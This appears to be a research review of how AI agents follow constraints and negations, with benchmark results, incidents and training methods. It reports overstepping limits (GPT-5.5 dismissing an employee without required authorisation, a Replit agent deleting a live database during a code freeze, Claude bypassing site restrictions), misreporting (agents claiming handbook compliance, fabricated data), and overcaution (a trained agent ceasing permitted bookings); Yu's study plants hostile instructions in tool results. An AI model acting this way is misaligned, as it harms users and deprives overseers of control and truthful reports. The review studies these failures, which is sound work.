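Small error rates add up quickly when a task has many constraints. In a test of long workplace tasks, even the best agent missed at least one requirement in almost two thirds of its attempts. But broken prohibitions seem to explain only a minority of such failures. In the one test that allows an estimate, agents broke a prohibition in about a quarter of their failed attempts at tasks that contained one, and some of those attempts would probably have failed anyway. None of the tests measures how much exceptions or substitutions contribute.

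### Ten constraints at 95% each

Suppose an agent meets each constraint in a task with probability p. Suppose also that its failures are independent, so that breaking one constraint makes it neither more nor less likely to break another. The probability that it meets all n constraints is then p^n. For ten constraints at 95% each, that is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

An agent that looks dependable on any single constraint therefore gets about four tasks in ten wrong. It would have to meet each constraint about 99% of the time to get nine tasks in ten right.

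| Success on each constraint | All of 5 | All of 10 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The risk of breaking a single prohibition grows in the same way with each chance the agent has to break it. If an agent that must not send anything without approval has a 0.5% chance of doing so at each step, the probability that it obeys for all of 30 steps is 0.995^30, or about 86%.

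Errors are rarely independent, so the true share of fully correct tasks can be higher or lower than a calculation that assumes independence would give. If each task has ten constraints and an agent meets each constraint 95% of the time, the share could be as low as 50%, if no two failures fall on the same task, or as high as 95%, if all ten constraints always fail together.

Vasileva found that failures on different rules for short texts were nearly independent, but an agent's failures tend to occur in the same tasks because one mistake can break several constraints. For example, an ordering agent that repeats the customer's usual burger from the order history brings back both the onions and the fries.

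Some tasks are also harder than others. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, the test of agents on customer-management software from the first section, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed an average of 85.53% of tasks over three rounds. If it had been equally likely to complete every task, it would have completed about 63% of them in all three rounds (0.8553^3). It completed 78.2% in all three, because it tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks each time.

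### Limits on tool calls and answers

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 questions that required calling tools. Each question came with an average of seven kinds of constraint. In one question, the model had to work out whether a monument is older than the telephone. It had at most 20 rounds, could use one tool only once, had to call that tool before another, and had to end its answer with a period.

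A program checked every step and told the model when it had broken a constraint. Ye and colleagues report two scores. The stricter one counts a case only if the model solved it without any violation. The other also accepts cases in which the model corrected all its violations after feedback. These are the scores of six of the models with reasoning turned on:

| Model | Solved with no violation | Solved, corrected violations allowed |
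|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.5% | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 34.2% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 14.8% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.2% | 11.8% |

No model reached 20% on the stricter score, and every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the cases. However, most of these violations had little to do with negation:

| What the constraint covers | How often models broke it |
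|---|---|
| Number of rounds and tool calls | Often, mostly by making too many calls in total |
| Length, format and content of the answer | Often, mostly by leaving out required content |
| Order of calls, and calls that must happen together | Less often |
| Using only the available tools, with the right fields and data types | Least often |

*CCTU* has twelve kinds of constraint, and none is an "except" clause or a substitution, though some rules about order are conditional. A limit on calls rules something out, but the model also has to keep count, so a violation doesn't show that it misunderstood the limit. Leaving out required content is the opposite of including something the user ruled out, such as onions after a request for "no onions".

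Ye and colleagues suspect that models make too many calls because training rewards them for solving a task no matter how many attempts it takes. They also think models drop required content when they summarise what their tools returned. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers tested neither.

We also can't tell from the low scores how much the constraints reduce accuracy, because the questions themselves are hard and Ye and colleagues don't report how often the same models answered them correctly without constraints. A language model wrote the constraints, and students had to revise 44 of the 200 cases, for instance because two constraints contradicted each other. Few real users would combine constraints in this way.

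### What feedback changed

Detailed feedback helped some models much more than others. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its violations, while every other model corrected less than 60% and o3 corrected only 18.6%. Opus broke more constraints than GPT-5.2 but corrected a larger share of them. Accepting corrected violations therefore more than doubled Opus's score but added only about six points to GPT-5.2's.

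Turning on reasoning did not reliably help models correct their violations. Four of the nine corrected noticeably more, but the others didn't improve and some got worse. In one case, Seed-2.0-Pro received feedback from the program that it had to call certain tools together. It reasoned that it had already called one of them and didn't need to call it again, so it never complied. Opus and Kimi K2.5 sometimes changed values that were already correct while trying to fix others.

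The program in this test also checked each step before carrying it out, so the agent got feedback while it could still correct a mistake. Feedback may come too late once an agent has sent an email or placed an order.

### Following a company handbook

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a setting more like an office job. Its 65 tasks take place in ten fictional companies, each with files, email and other everyday software. The requests are ordinary, such as dealing with the day's unread emails, but a handbook of 20 to 124 pages determines what the agent may do. In several tasks, the agent has to notify the right person instead of carrying out the request.

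Programs check 824 criteria, an average of 12.7 per task. Of these criteria, 28% require that the agent did nothing prohibited. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. Of the 30 combinations of model and settings on the July 2026 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 with maximum reasoning did best, passing 36.2% of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 23.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 21.9%.

If failures were independent, Fable 5's score would correspond to meeting each criterion about 92% of the time (0.362^(1/12.7)). But the failures are clearly not independent. Panavas and colleagues also counted how many attempts would pass if they forgave one failed criterion. Under independence, that share would be

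p^n + n·p^(n−1)·(1 − p).

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 21.5% of attempts under the strict rule, and for both this predicts about 57%. The actual figures were about 46% for Opus and 32% for GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 failed, it usually failed several criteria at once. The number of criteria varied from 3 to 27 per task, which explains some of the gap between the predicted and actual figures, but probably not all of the gap for GPT-5.5.

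Panavas and colleagues also read through failed attempts. In one task, the handbook allows only two named people to authorise a dismissal, and they must do so in writing. A vice president who is neither of them emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately. In every attempt the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal, cutting off the employee's access and announcing the departure to colleagues. In one attempt, it searched for written authorisation from the two people, found none and went ahead anyway. It had evidently interpreted the rule correctly and kept track of it, so it appears to have chosen to override it.

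Opus 4.8 made a different kind of mistake in a finance task, where it applied the right rule but got a fact wrong. Expenses above $5,000 needed a manager's approval, but the message approving one $7,500 item came from the junior analyst who had spent the money. Opus found the message and looked up who had posted it, but confused the analyst with the company's finance controller and cleared the item.

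In a pharmacy task, the agent had to check that a patient's laboratory results were no more than six months old before sending a request to the insurer. The results were one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening them, although the date was also in the file name. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) distinguishes forbidden actions from omitted steps. Here, skipping the check led to a forbidden action, and that one omission made the agent fail every criterion about prohibited behaviour in the task.

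Even a careful agent can break a rule if it has no access to the facts that decide whether the rule applies. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that users can't always warn the agent, because they may not know, or may not remember at the time, which documents are restricted. Gemini, however, did have access to the relevant facts, because the results were in the case folder.

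Gemini nevertheless reported that it had processed the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure." Panavas and colleagues found that in nearly every failed attempt, the agent confidently stated at the end that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had violated. A manager who read only these reports would have no reason to check the work.

Panavas and colleagues conclude that a handbook loses influence as the agent reads other material and makes more tool calls. That may explain some failures, but not the dismissal in which GPT-5.5 looked for the required authorisation and then acted without it. In that case, the vice president's order seems to have outweighed a rule the agent had just checked. The researchers don't report how common each kind of failure was, or how many of the failed criteria were prohibitions.

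### Incidents on live systems

In July 2025, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. According to SFist (2025), he had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. Lemkin said the agent then invented reports and user data to cover up what it had done.

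In screenshots that Lemkin published, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and disregarded his instruction to show him all changes before making them. This is weak evidence of an override, because the agent wrote it after the event, in answer to an angry user, and the explanation may not describe what caused the deletion.

The agent's statements were also unreliable. It told Lemkin that he could not recover the database, but The Stack points out that Replit's documentation describes a way to restore an earlier version of a project, including its database. The agent is unlikely to have misread an instruction as plain as a freeze, but it could have lost track of it during a long session, as agents did after compaction in Wang and colleagues' tests, and recalled it only when Lemkin complained.

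*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) gives more recent examples. During testing and internal use, Anthropic found that Claude had sometimes submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, or got around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. The company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

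These cases differ from a misunderstood "no onions" because an access restriction is often a technical barrier, not a sentence an agent could misread. An agent that works around a barrier has presumably noticed it, but it may have either knowingly overridden a rule or mistaken the barrier for an ordinary technical problem it was supposed to solve. A wrongly submitted form is harder to classify because an agent can submit one without having been given a rule against it.

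These incidents confirm that agents also cross such limits outside simulated companies. The reports don't say how many sessions passed without trouble, so they don't show how often this happens.

### How much of the loss comes from prohibitions?

*CRM-Agent-Bench* provides the best available estimate because it scores compliance with prohibitions separately from the rest of the task. Sixteen systems each attempted 165 tasks with at least one prohibition, such as a tool the agent must not use or a record it must not change.

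| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no prohibition broken | 1,764 | 66.8% |
| Failed, no prohibition broken | 644 | 24.4% |
| Failed, prohibition broken | 232 | 8.8% |

If the agents had obeyed every prohibition and made no other mistake in the 232 attempts in the last row, they would have completed 75.6% of attempts instead of 66.8%. Broken prohibitions therefore account for at most 8.8 of the 33.2 percentage points lost on these tasks.

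The real contribution is probably smaller, since agents often fail in several ways at once. Of a further 3,330 runs with six of the systems, on tasks with and without prohibitions, 592 failed. Only 20 failed solely because the agent attempted a forbidden call or used a forbidden value in a call. Another 86 failed solely because the agent left out a required call, 110 solely because of what it told the user, and 335 because of several errors together. In one run, GPT-5.5 took two payments and sent both receipts but never entered either transaction in the company's log.

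Agents also did better on the 390 tasks without a prohibition, completing 82.1% of attempts. Broken prohibitions explain only part of this 15-point gap. If agents had broken none, their success rate on tasks with a prohibition would still have been no higher than 75.6%, so those tasks must have been harder in other ways too.

However, the agents may have broken few prohibitions partly because they had few opportunities to do so. For each message, the test's software gave the agent only the tools for one type of work. In 42.6% of the runs on tasks that restricted a tool, the agent never had that tool. An agent with access to every tool might break more prohibitions.

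In one task, a user asked to reschedule another customer's appointment and claimed to have permission. All sixteen systems had a tool for cancelling appointments. Ten tried to cancel the existing appointment straight away, and three more tried after the user asked again. Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never tried.

The booking system rejected all 19 attempts because the appointment belonged to someone else, so no harm resulted, but the benchmark still counts an attempt as a violation. This is strict because some agents may have expected the booking system to check the user's claim. Twelve of the 13 AI systems that tried also gave the user a reply that passed the benchmark's check of what agents say, so anyone who judged them by the conversation alone would have missed the attempt.

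The 8.8 points are also the most that broken prohibitions of any kind could have reduced the share of tasks done correctly, and misunderstood negations may explain only some of that reduction. An agent that tries to move another customer's appointment may understand the ban but believe the user's claim, just as GPT-5.5 knew the rule but followed the vice president's order. It is unknown how many of the 232 attempts involved a misread "not", a forgotten rule or a deliberate override.

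There is no comparable estimate for exceptions and substitutions. *CRM-Agent-Bench* doesn't score them separately, and an agent that overlooks an exception may skip a step, which the benchmark would record as a missing call. Some of the 644 failures that didn't involve a broken prohibition could therefore be errors with exceptions or substitutions. *iPrefBench* can't provide an estimate either, because many of its failures came from agents not asking questions.

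## Which training methods improve the handling of negation, and by how much?

Training can greatly reduce errors with negation, but the largest measured gain comes from a robot that researchers tested on the same negated instructions they had used to train it. Methods tested on new questions or rules also help, with gains ranging from less than one percentage point to almost 40. Some methods have serious side effects. After training, one agent broke far fewer rules but stopped completing a whole group of permitted tasks.

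### Teaching a robot to leave out the chips

Many robots that follow instructions in ordinary language run on vision-language-action models. These models take camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction, and produce a short sequence of movements. They learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot carrying out commands such as "Place the fries on the plate". The commands rarely say what to avoid.

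Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, trained three of these models on positive commands and then gave them negated ones in simulation. The best, π0.5, succeeded with 92.77% of positive commands but only 2.60% of negated ones. Picking at random would have succeeded far more often, since many of the scenes offer only two options. The model seems to have chosen whatever object the instruction named, presumably because that had always been the right one in its training.

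NegaAlign links each negated instruction to commands the robot already knows. For example, it links "Place any food except the chips on the plate" to two permitted commands, placing the fries and placing the hamburger, and to one excluded command, placing the chips.

Training starts with an image from an existing recording, such as one of the robot putting the fries on the plate. The original model processes the image twice, once with the fries command and once with the chips command. The training program identifies which parts of the image the model represents differently. It then pairs the image with the negated instruction and adjusts a few added layers so that the model represents those parts as it does for the fries command.

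This training needs no new demonstrations because the robot can already move the fries. The negated instruction only has to trigger the right existing skill, so the training uses neither the recorded movements nor the part of the model that generates movements.

### What the added layers do

For π0.5, Li and colleagues inserted eight small layers, which contain about 0.3% of the model's parameters, and left everything else unchanged. Each layer proposes a change to the model's representation of the instruction that moves it towards a permitted command. A gate, which is a number g between 0 and 1, controls how much of that change the layer applies. If h is the representation of one token and Δh the proposed change, the layer passes on

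h + g·Δh.

Training pushes the gate value g towards 1 for negated instructions and towards 0 for positive ones, so positive instructions pass through almost unchanged. When the researchers replaced these layers with ungated ones, the robot still followed 86.65% of negated instructions, but its success rate on positive instructions fell from 92.51% to 40.52%.

The step that aligns the image is just as important. Without it, success with negated instructions was only 21.35%. This seems to be because the instruction guides the robot mainly by changing how the model represents what the camera sees. In a separate experiment, when the researchers stopped the instruction from influencing that representation, permitted and excluded commands led to almost the same movements. Blocking the direct path from the instruction to the movements made little difference in the deeper layers.

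### Results in simulation and on a real robot

NegaBench, Li and colleagues' simulated test, has ten scenes. Its instructions exclude an object, an attribute ("not red"), one end of a comparison ("not the nearest one"), a destination, or several of these at once. As in the first section, an attempt fails if it breaks any exclusion.

| Training | π0.5, positive | π0.5, negated | π0, negated | GR00T, negated |
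|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive demonstrations only | 92.77% | 2.60% | 15.40% | 1.05% |
| Positive and negated demonstrations | 91.41% | 88.60% | 71.25% | 68.85% |
| NegaAlign | 92.51% | 88.45% | 63.30% | 57.75% |
| Positive only, with a second model rewriting the instruction | 71.58% | 55.70% | Not tested | Not tested |

On the π0.5 model, NegaAlign did as well as training on 800 demonstrations of negated instructions. On the other two models, it was 8 and 11 points behind. Recording negated demonstrations therefore looks like the better choice for a developer who has the resources. NegaAlign took 4.6 hours on π0.5 and the full training took 179.9 hours, but NegaAlign starts from a model that has already learned the positive commands.

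The last row shows a different approach, in which a small vision-language model rewrote each instruction as a positive command based on the scene, such as changing "pick up the drink that is not red" to "pick up the green drink". On instructions that exclude objects by an attribute such as color, the robot succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 94.5% for NegaAlign. But the rewriting model also dropped the exception from "place any food except the chips on the plate", changing it to "place any food on the plate".

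Li and colleagues conclude that rewriting doesn't work well in this setting, but their comparison put it at a disadvantage. The rewriting model had only two billion parameters and wasn't trained on the benchmark's sentences. It also rewrote the positive commands, which lowered their success rate by 21 points. A larger model that rewrote only the negated instructions might do much better.

The researchers then tried NegaAlign on a real robot arm, with 50 attempts at each of five household instructions.

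| Instruction | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|
| Put meat and vegetables on the plates without mixing them | 9 | 40 |
| Put the clothes in the basket, but not the socks | 4 | 47 |
| Put everything in the cabinet except the diamond | 1 | 50 |
| Put a bowl in the microwave, except the stainless-steel one | 0 | 48 |
| Hand over a piece of tableware, but not the knife | 17 | 37 |
| All five | 31 of 250 (12.4%) | 222 of 250 (88.8%) |

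The robot's success with positive commands hardly changed after the NegaAlign training, falling from 229 of 250 attempts to 227. In half of those attempts, the robot was asked for exactly what the negated instruction had excluded. When told to hand over the knife, for example, it did so in 21 of 25 attempts after training, compared with 19 before, so NegaAlign hadn't simply taught it to avoid knives.

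The robot still failed the knife instruction in 13 of 50 attempts. When asked directly for the spoon, it succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts, so clumsiness would explain only about four of the 13 failures. In some of the others, it may well have handed over the knife.

### Familiar sentences

The main weakness of these results is that Li and colleagues tested the robot on the same negated instructions they used in training, 13 in simulation and five in the real world. Only the scenes varied. Their goal was to adapt the robot to a given set of instructions, and they report no test on an unseen exclusion.

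The added layers could therefore have learned something close to a lookup table that maps 13 sentences to 14 permitted commands. The model does have to register which food the instruction names, because some scenes come with opposite instructions, such as "except the chips" and "except the fries". But that doesn't show that it could handle "except the hamburger", which was never among the training exclusions. The robot already knows how to place all three foods, so this would be easy to test.

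### Larger corrections for confident answers

Yoon and colleagues tested their training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), on new questions. ALiT exaggerates the change that "not" makes to a model's scores, which is often too small, and trains the model to reproduce the exaggerated change.

Let z be the model's scores for the ordinary question and z_not its scores for the negated one. The target is

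z + β·(z_not − z).

Setting β = 1 leaves the model's behavior unchanged. ALiT picks the smallest β at which some other token leads the original answer by at least as much as the original answer led the runner-up in the ordinary question.

In the earlier example, "Madrid" scored 5 and "Paris" 3, and "not" lowered "Madrid" to 4. "Madrid" had led by 2 points, so "Paris" must end up 2 points ahead. "Madrid" must therefore fall to 1, a drop of 4 points instead of 1, so β is 4. If "Madrid" had started at 8 and "not" had still lowered it by only one point, the lead would have been 5 and β would have to be 10. ALiT caps β at 20 and also penalises the model for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

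Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on pairs of factual questions from the PopQA dataset. They tested it on held-out PopQA questions and five other benchmarks, which include logic problems and questions about pictures. They compared ALiT with three standard methods. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to give a particular alternative answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer that alternative to the original answer. Unlikelihood training only makes the original answer less likely.

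| Method | Changed its answer, PopQA | Changed its answer, other benchmarks | Changed it to the right kind of thing, other benchmarks | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1% | 46.9% | 45.4% | 78.04% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 82.9% | 77.68% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 85.7% | 76.98% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 99.2% | 52.2% | 77.36% |
| Unlikelihood training | 99.95% | 89.4% | 51.6% | 77.95% |

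The fourth column combines two of the published rates, because an answer that changes from "Madrid" to something that isn't a city is useless. By this combined rate, DPO and unlikelihood training hardly improved on the original model.

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to rely on stock answers, although it looks slightly better than ALiT. On PopQA, the most frequent answer in each category made up 92% of the fine-tuned model's answers on average, compared with about 13% with ALiT. When the question ruled out the model's favourite answer, the original model changed its answer 34.2% of the time. Fine-tuning lowered this rate to 18.8%, while ALiT raised it to 40.2%.

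That last figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't fit ALiT's overall rates of 96.6% and 85.0%. The same breakdown gives ALiT 67.1% on the remaining questions, and an overall average can't be higher than both of its parts, so the breakdown must use different questions or a different weighting. It still suggests that ALiT performs worst when the excluded answer is the model's preferred one.

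Every method reduced general ability only slightly, and unlikelihood training reduced it slightly less than ALiT. The score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, was almost the same before ALiT (80.2%) and after it (80.4%), so learning to answer "What is not the capital of Spain?" didn't noticeably improve instruction following in general. Yoon and colleagues didn't compare ALiT with a version that requires the same margin for every question, so the gains may not depend on the adjustment for confidence.

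### More practice with negated text

Another approach is to give a model extra training on negation before it is trained for a particular task. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) describes two exercises using Wikipedia sentences. In the first, the model is given one sentence and predicts whether the next one contains a negation. In the second, it is given two sentences and predicts whether the second is the true continuation of the first. For example, the true continuation of "The computer screen stayed blank" is "It didn't display any images", and the false one is "It displayed some images".

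The two exercises were tested on BERT and RoBERTa, which are small, older models. The main test was CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that exist in several versions, with the negation reworded, moved or removed. After training on both exercises, RoBERTa-large's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.3%, and the share of questions it answered correctly for every version of the passage rose from 29.6% to 34.8%. The exercises added or removed negations using only "not", "n't" and "never", but CondaQA contains more than 200 negation cues, so the benefit must extend beyond the words used in training.

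The most accurate version, trained on both exercises, also got the most worse at completing factual statements. On one collection of statements with a missing word, RoBERTa-large's score fell from 15.5% to 3.7%. With the second exercise alone, its score stayed at 15.5%, and it achieved nearly all of the gain on CondaQA, scoring 68.0%.

Newer models seem to benefit less. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) extended the first exercise to 214 cues, including words such as "unable" and phrases such as "rather than". The best version raised accuracy on CondaQA from 48.6% to 50.1% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 58.9% to 59.6% for the 3B model, though the 3B gain is not statistically significant. On another test, choosing which of two documents matched a query, the 3B model improved from 47.8% to 51.3%, about what it would get by guessing.

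Tan and Blanco report a far larger gain for RoBERTa-large, from 54.1% to 68.0%. However, Rezaei and Blanco measured 64.9% for the same model without the exercises, and the two studies' final scores were about the same. Most of the gain Tan and Blanco report seems to come from their lower starting score.

In *Commonsense Knowledge with Negation*, Wang, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge whether if-then statements make sense, including statements with an added "not". "If the person is hungry, then the person wants to eat food" makes sense, but adding "not" to the second half makes it nonsensical. Other statements still make sense with a "not" added. This training raised accuracy on CondaQA from 68.7% to 71.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 65.1% to 69.7% for Qwen2 7B. Similar training on existing collections, without the added negations, lowered both scores slightly, so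 the gain seems to come from the negations.

Using a larger model helped more than any of this training. Llama 3.1 70B scored 77.5% on CondaQA without any special practice.

### Rewarding compliance with rules

All of these methods teach a model to understand or answer something. Reinforcement learning targets behaviour more directly, by having the model attempt many tasks and making the actions that earned a reward more likely.

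Some training methods aim to improve instruction following in general. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for each instruction that a program can confirm it followed. The paper tests the model on kinds of instructions it wasn't trained on. In *VerIF* (2025), programs check length, format and keywords, and a language model judges everything else. Both methods treat a ban as one constraint among many, so a higher overall score wouldn't show whether models had become better at obeying bans.

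The reward in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* is a weighted sum over the instructions. If a burger order had ten equally weighted constraints, a burger whose only fault was unwanted onions would still get 90% of the reward, but it would score zero under the stricter measure from the first section.

*Instructions are all you need* (2025) trains a judge for constraints that no program can check. It uses pairs of answers, one written with the constraint and one without, and labels the second as breaking it. This labeling makes sense for a request such as "use a formal style", but it is riskier for bans, because an answer written without the ban may leave out the forbidden thing anyway and be mislabeled. The labels agreed closely with human judgments overall, so such errors may have been rare in this data.

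Two studies from 2026 focus on agents that take forbidden actions. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) had an agent based on Qwen3-8B carry out simulated banking, travel and office tasks under written policies. A banking rule, for example, might allow transfers only to people the account holder has named. The tool results contained planted instructions that could lead the agent to break the rules. A program checked every tool call against the policy.

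Yu then built 113 training pairs from the agent's own attempts. In each pair, the preferred attempt completed the task without a violation and the rejected one contained a forbidden call. After DPO training on these pairs, the share of attempts with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3% on new tasks, and overall task success rose from 35.5% to 39.9%.

The violations in the rejected attempts were what mattered:

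| Rejected attempts used in training | Attempts with a violation afterwards |
|---|---|
| Failures without a violation | 31.9% |
| Any failures, 55% of them with a violation | 20.2% |
| Attempts with a violation, cut off after the forbidden call | 10.3% |

The training also helped with new rules. When Yu left one set of tasks and its policy out of the training, the violation rate on those tasks still fell from 34.8% to 16.7%.

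But success on travel tasks that required the agent to change something, such as making a booking, fell from 64.3% to zero. Gains on office tasks kept the overall average steady. Yu concludes that training works best when restricted actions appear in both permitted and forbidden contexts. If an agent sees bookings mostly in rejected attempts, it may learn to stop booking. Yu also measured violations with the same program that had selected the training pairs, so any mistake in how the program applies the policy would affect both the training and the measurements.

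Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, studied the risk of teaching an agent to do nothing. In simplified form, their reward is

outcome + β × (required steps taken) − λ × (forbidden actions),

where β and λ set the size of the credit and the penalty. An agent that receives only the penalty does best by doing nothing, which scores zero. When Li and Shi trained agents this way, task success fell to zero in every run. Rewarding the outcome as well gives the agent a reason to act.

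The penalty also helps when the agent keeps failing. This kind of training compares several attempts at the same task, so if all of them fail and only the outcome counts, the agent has nothing to learn from. With a penalty, the failed attempts that deleted files still score lower than those that didn't.

On a test that uses real computer commands, a Qwen3-4B agent trained with penalties took 0.66 harmful actions per attempt, compared with 3.71 for one trained on outcomes alone. It also took about three times as many productive actions, so it wasn't avoiding harm by being passive. Both versions completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so this test can't show whether penalties would reduce a capable agent's performance. On simpler tasks, Li and Shi found high success rates and almost no violations. The most reliable results there came from also rewarding required steps, showing the agent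 a few examples of compliant behaviour and reducing the penalties later in training.

### Gains, transfer and side effects

The sizes of these gains aren't directly comparable, because the tests and the starting points differ so much.

| Method and model | Gain | New wording or rules | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegaAlign, π0.5 | Negated commands: 2.6% to 88.5% | No test on new exclusions | Positive commands: 92.8% to 92.5% |
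| ALiT, Gemma 3 12B | Changed answers: 58.1% to 96.6% | Five other benchmarks: 46.9% to 85.0% | General ability: 78.0% to 77.7% |
| Both Wikipedia exercises, RoBERTa-large | CondaQA: 64.9% to 68.3% | Practised three cues, tested on over 200 | One test of facts: 15.5% to 3.7% |
| If-then statements, Llama 3.1 8B | CondaQA: 68.7% to 71.5% | CondaQA was not part of the training | Correct both with and without the negation: 44.4% to 46.4% |
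| Preference pairs, Qwen3-8B | Attempts with a violation: 37.2% to 10.3% | Unseen policy: 34.8% to 16.7% | Travel tasks that change something: 64.3% to 0% |
| Outcome reward with penalties, Qwen3-4B | 0.66 harmful actions instead of 3.71 | Simpler tests used new tasks but the same rules | Success: 9.7% with penalties, 12.2% without |

The evidence of transfer is strongest for ALiT and the preference pairs. But ALiT's new benchmarks still use the same odd kind of question, and the preference pairs teach an agent to follow standing policies rather than a customer's one-off request. None of these methods has been tested on turning an instruction like "no onions" into a tool call. The closest result comes from the earlier experiment, in which small ordering models made fewer silent errors after training on a plain-word format. Zhou and colleagues improved accuracy on negated statements without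 training, by disabling attention in the later layers.

NegaAlign was not tested on new sentences. This matters little for a robot or ordering system with a short, fixed list of exclusions, because the developer can train and test on the whole list. An agent that takes open-ended requests needs to be tested on exclusions that weren't in its training data. In both cases, the test should include permitted requests for the same items and actions, because Yu's agent would have looked like a clear success if only violations and average task success had been counted.

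## Which prompts and checks catch the errors?

A program that checks the agent's final action against a list of the user's exclusions can catch a violation even if the agent has forgotten or overridden the exclusion, but only if the list is correct. Rewording a request improves results in some tests and worsens them in others. Agents often continue when they should stop and ask. Language models that review finished work find most planted errors but also raise many false alarms.

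An agent can misunderstand an instruction, lose track of it, override it or misreport what it did. The table shows which of these failures each kind of check can catch.

| Check | Misunderstood | Lost | Overridden | Misreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or rewording in the prompt | Sometimes | Only if repeated later | No evidence | No |
| Question to the user | If the agent notices a doubt | If the question reveals the gap | If the agent stops first | No |
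| Filter on the action | If the extracted rule is right | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review of the record | If the reviewer has the right rule | Yes, afterwards | Yes, afterwards | If the reviewer also reads the report |

### Warnings in the prompt

Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, tested four short additions to a prompt for judging whether sentences are true or false. They used about 90,000 sentences from the *This is not a Dataset* collection. One addition told the model to "pay attention to any negation" and listed words such as "not" and "never". Another warned about negation and about "distractors", meaning sentences that don't make sense. The other two gave the model a persona, such as "You are an expert in analysing negations in sentences."

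| Model | No addition | Warning: distractors | Warning: negation words | Persona: linguist | Persona: negation expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 2B | 57.8% | 60.9% | 60.3% | 60.2% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.9% | 68.6% | 66.3% | 64.4% | 64.7% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 53.6% | 53.0% | 50.0% | 51.9% | 50.7% |

The largest gain was about three percentage points, and every addition made Qwen1.5-1.8B worse. Two older models, FLAN-T5 Base and GPT-2 Large, stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

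The largest improvement came on sentences with distractors, where the warning that listed negation words raised Granite's accuracy from 7.2% to 32.4%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. The same warning lowered FLAN-T5 Base's accuracy on these sentences from 90.5% to 77.4%. A model that scores 90% on one kind of sentence and 51% overall is probably giving the same answer most of the time, so the warnings may have mainly changed which answer the models favoured, rather than how well they understood negation.

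Swapping the order of the question and the distractor warning had almost as large an effect as the warnings themselves. Accuracy fell from 53.0% to 50.6% for Qwen1.5-1.8B and rose from 60.4% to 62.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version. FLAN-T5's accuracy barely changed, so Barreto and Jana suggest that stability depends on how a model encodes word position. But FLAN-T5 was close to 50% in either order, and its accuracy had little room to fall.

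The warning about negation words increased models' attention to them. In Qwen2.5-14B, the attention score for the last negation word rose from 621 to 830, but accuracy fell slightly. These were small models that answered immediately and took no actions, so the results are weak evidence of how a warning would affect a current agent. A warning can also backfire in a strong model, as it did when Simpson and colleagues warned Claude Opus 4.6 about chains of exceptions.

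### Saying what to do instead

Tang suggested that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", but never wrote the same rule both ways. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, did. They gave models 100 short questions, each with a required answer length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and changed only the wording of the length rule. A program counted the words. These are the averages for eleven models, with eight words as the example:

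| Wording | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly eight words" | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words" | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than eight words" | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than eight" | 28.9% |
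| "Use no word count except eight" | 18.7% |

The last row comes from a second run, in which the positive wording scored 49.2%. Five human annotators mostly agreed that the wordings they judged asked for exactly the stated number of words, so the instructions weren't too ambiguous to follow.

The positive wording beat the direct ban by 10 points and the "except" version by about 30. Negation can't fully explain these gaps, because the double negative in the first row did as well as the plain order. The top three wordings all contain the phrase "exactly eight words", and models may simply respond to that phrase. A comparison on nine models supports this. Moving the number to the end of a positive sentence ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight") lowered success from 54.9% to 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for "avoid ... other than".

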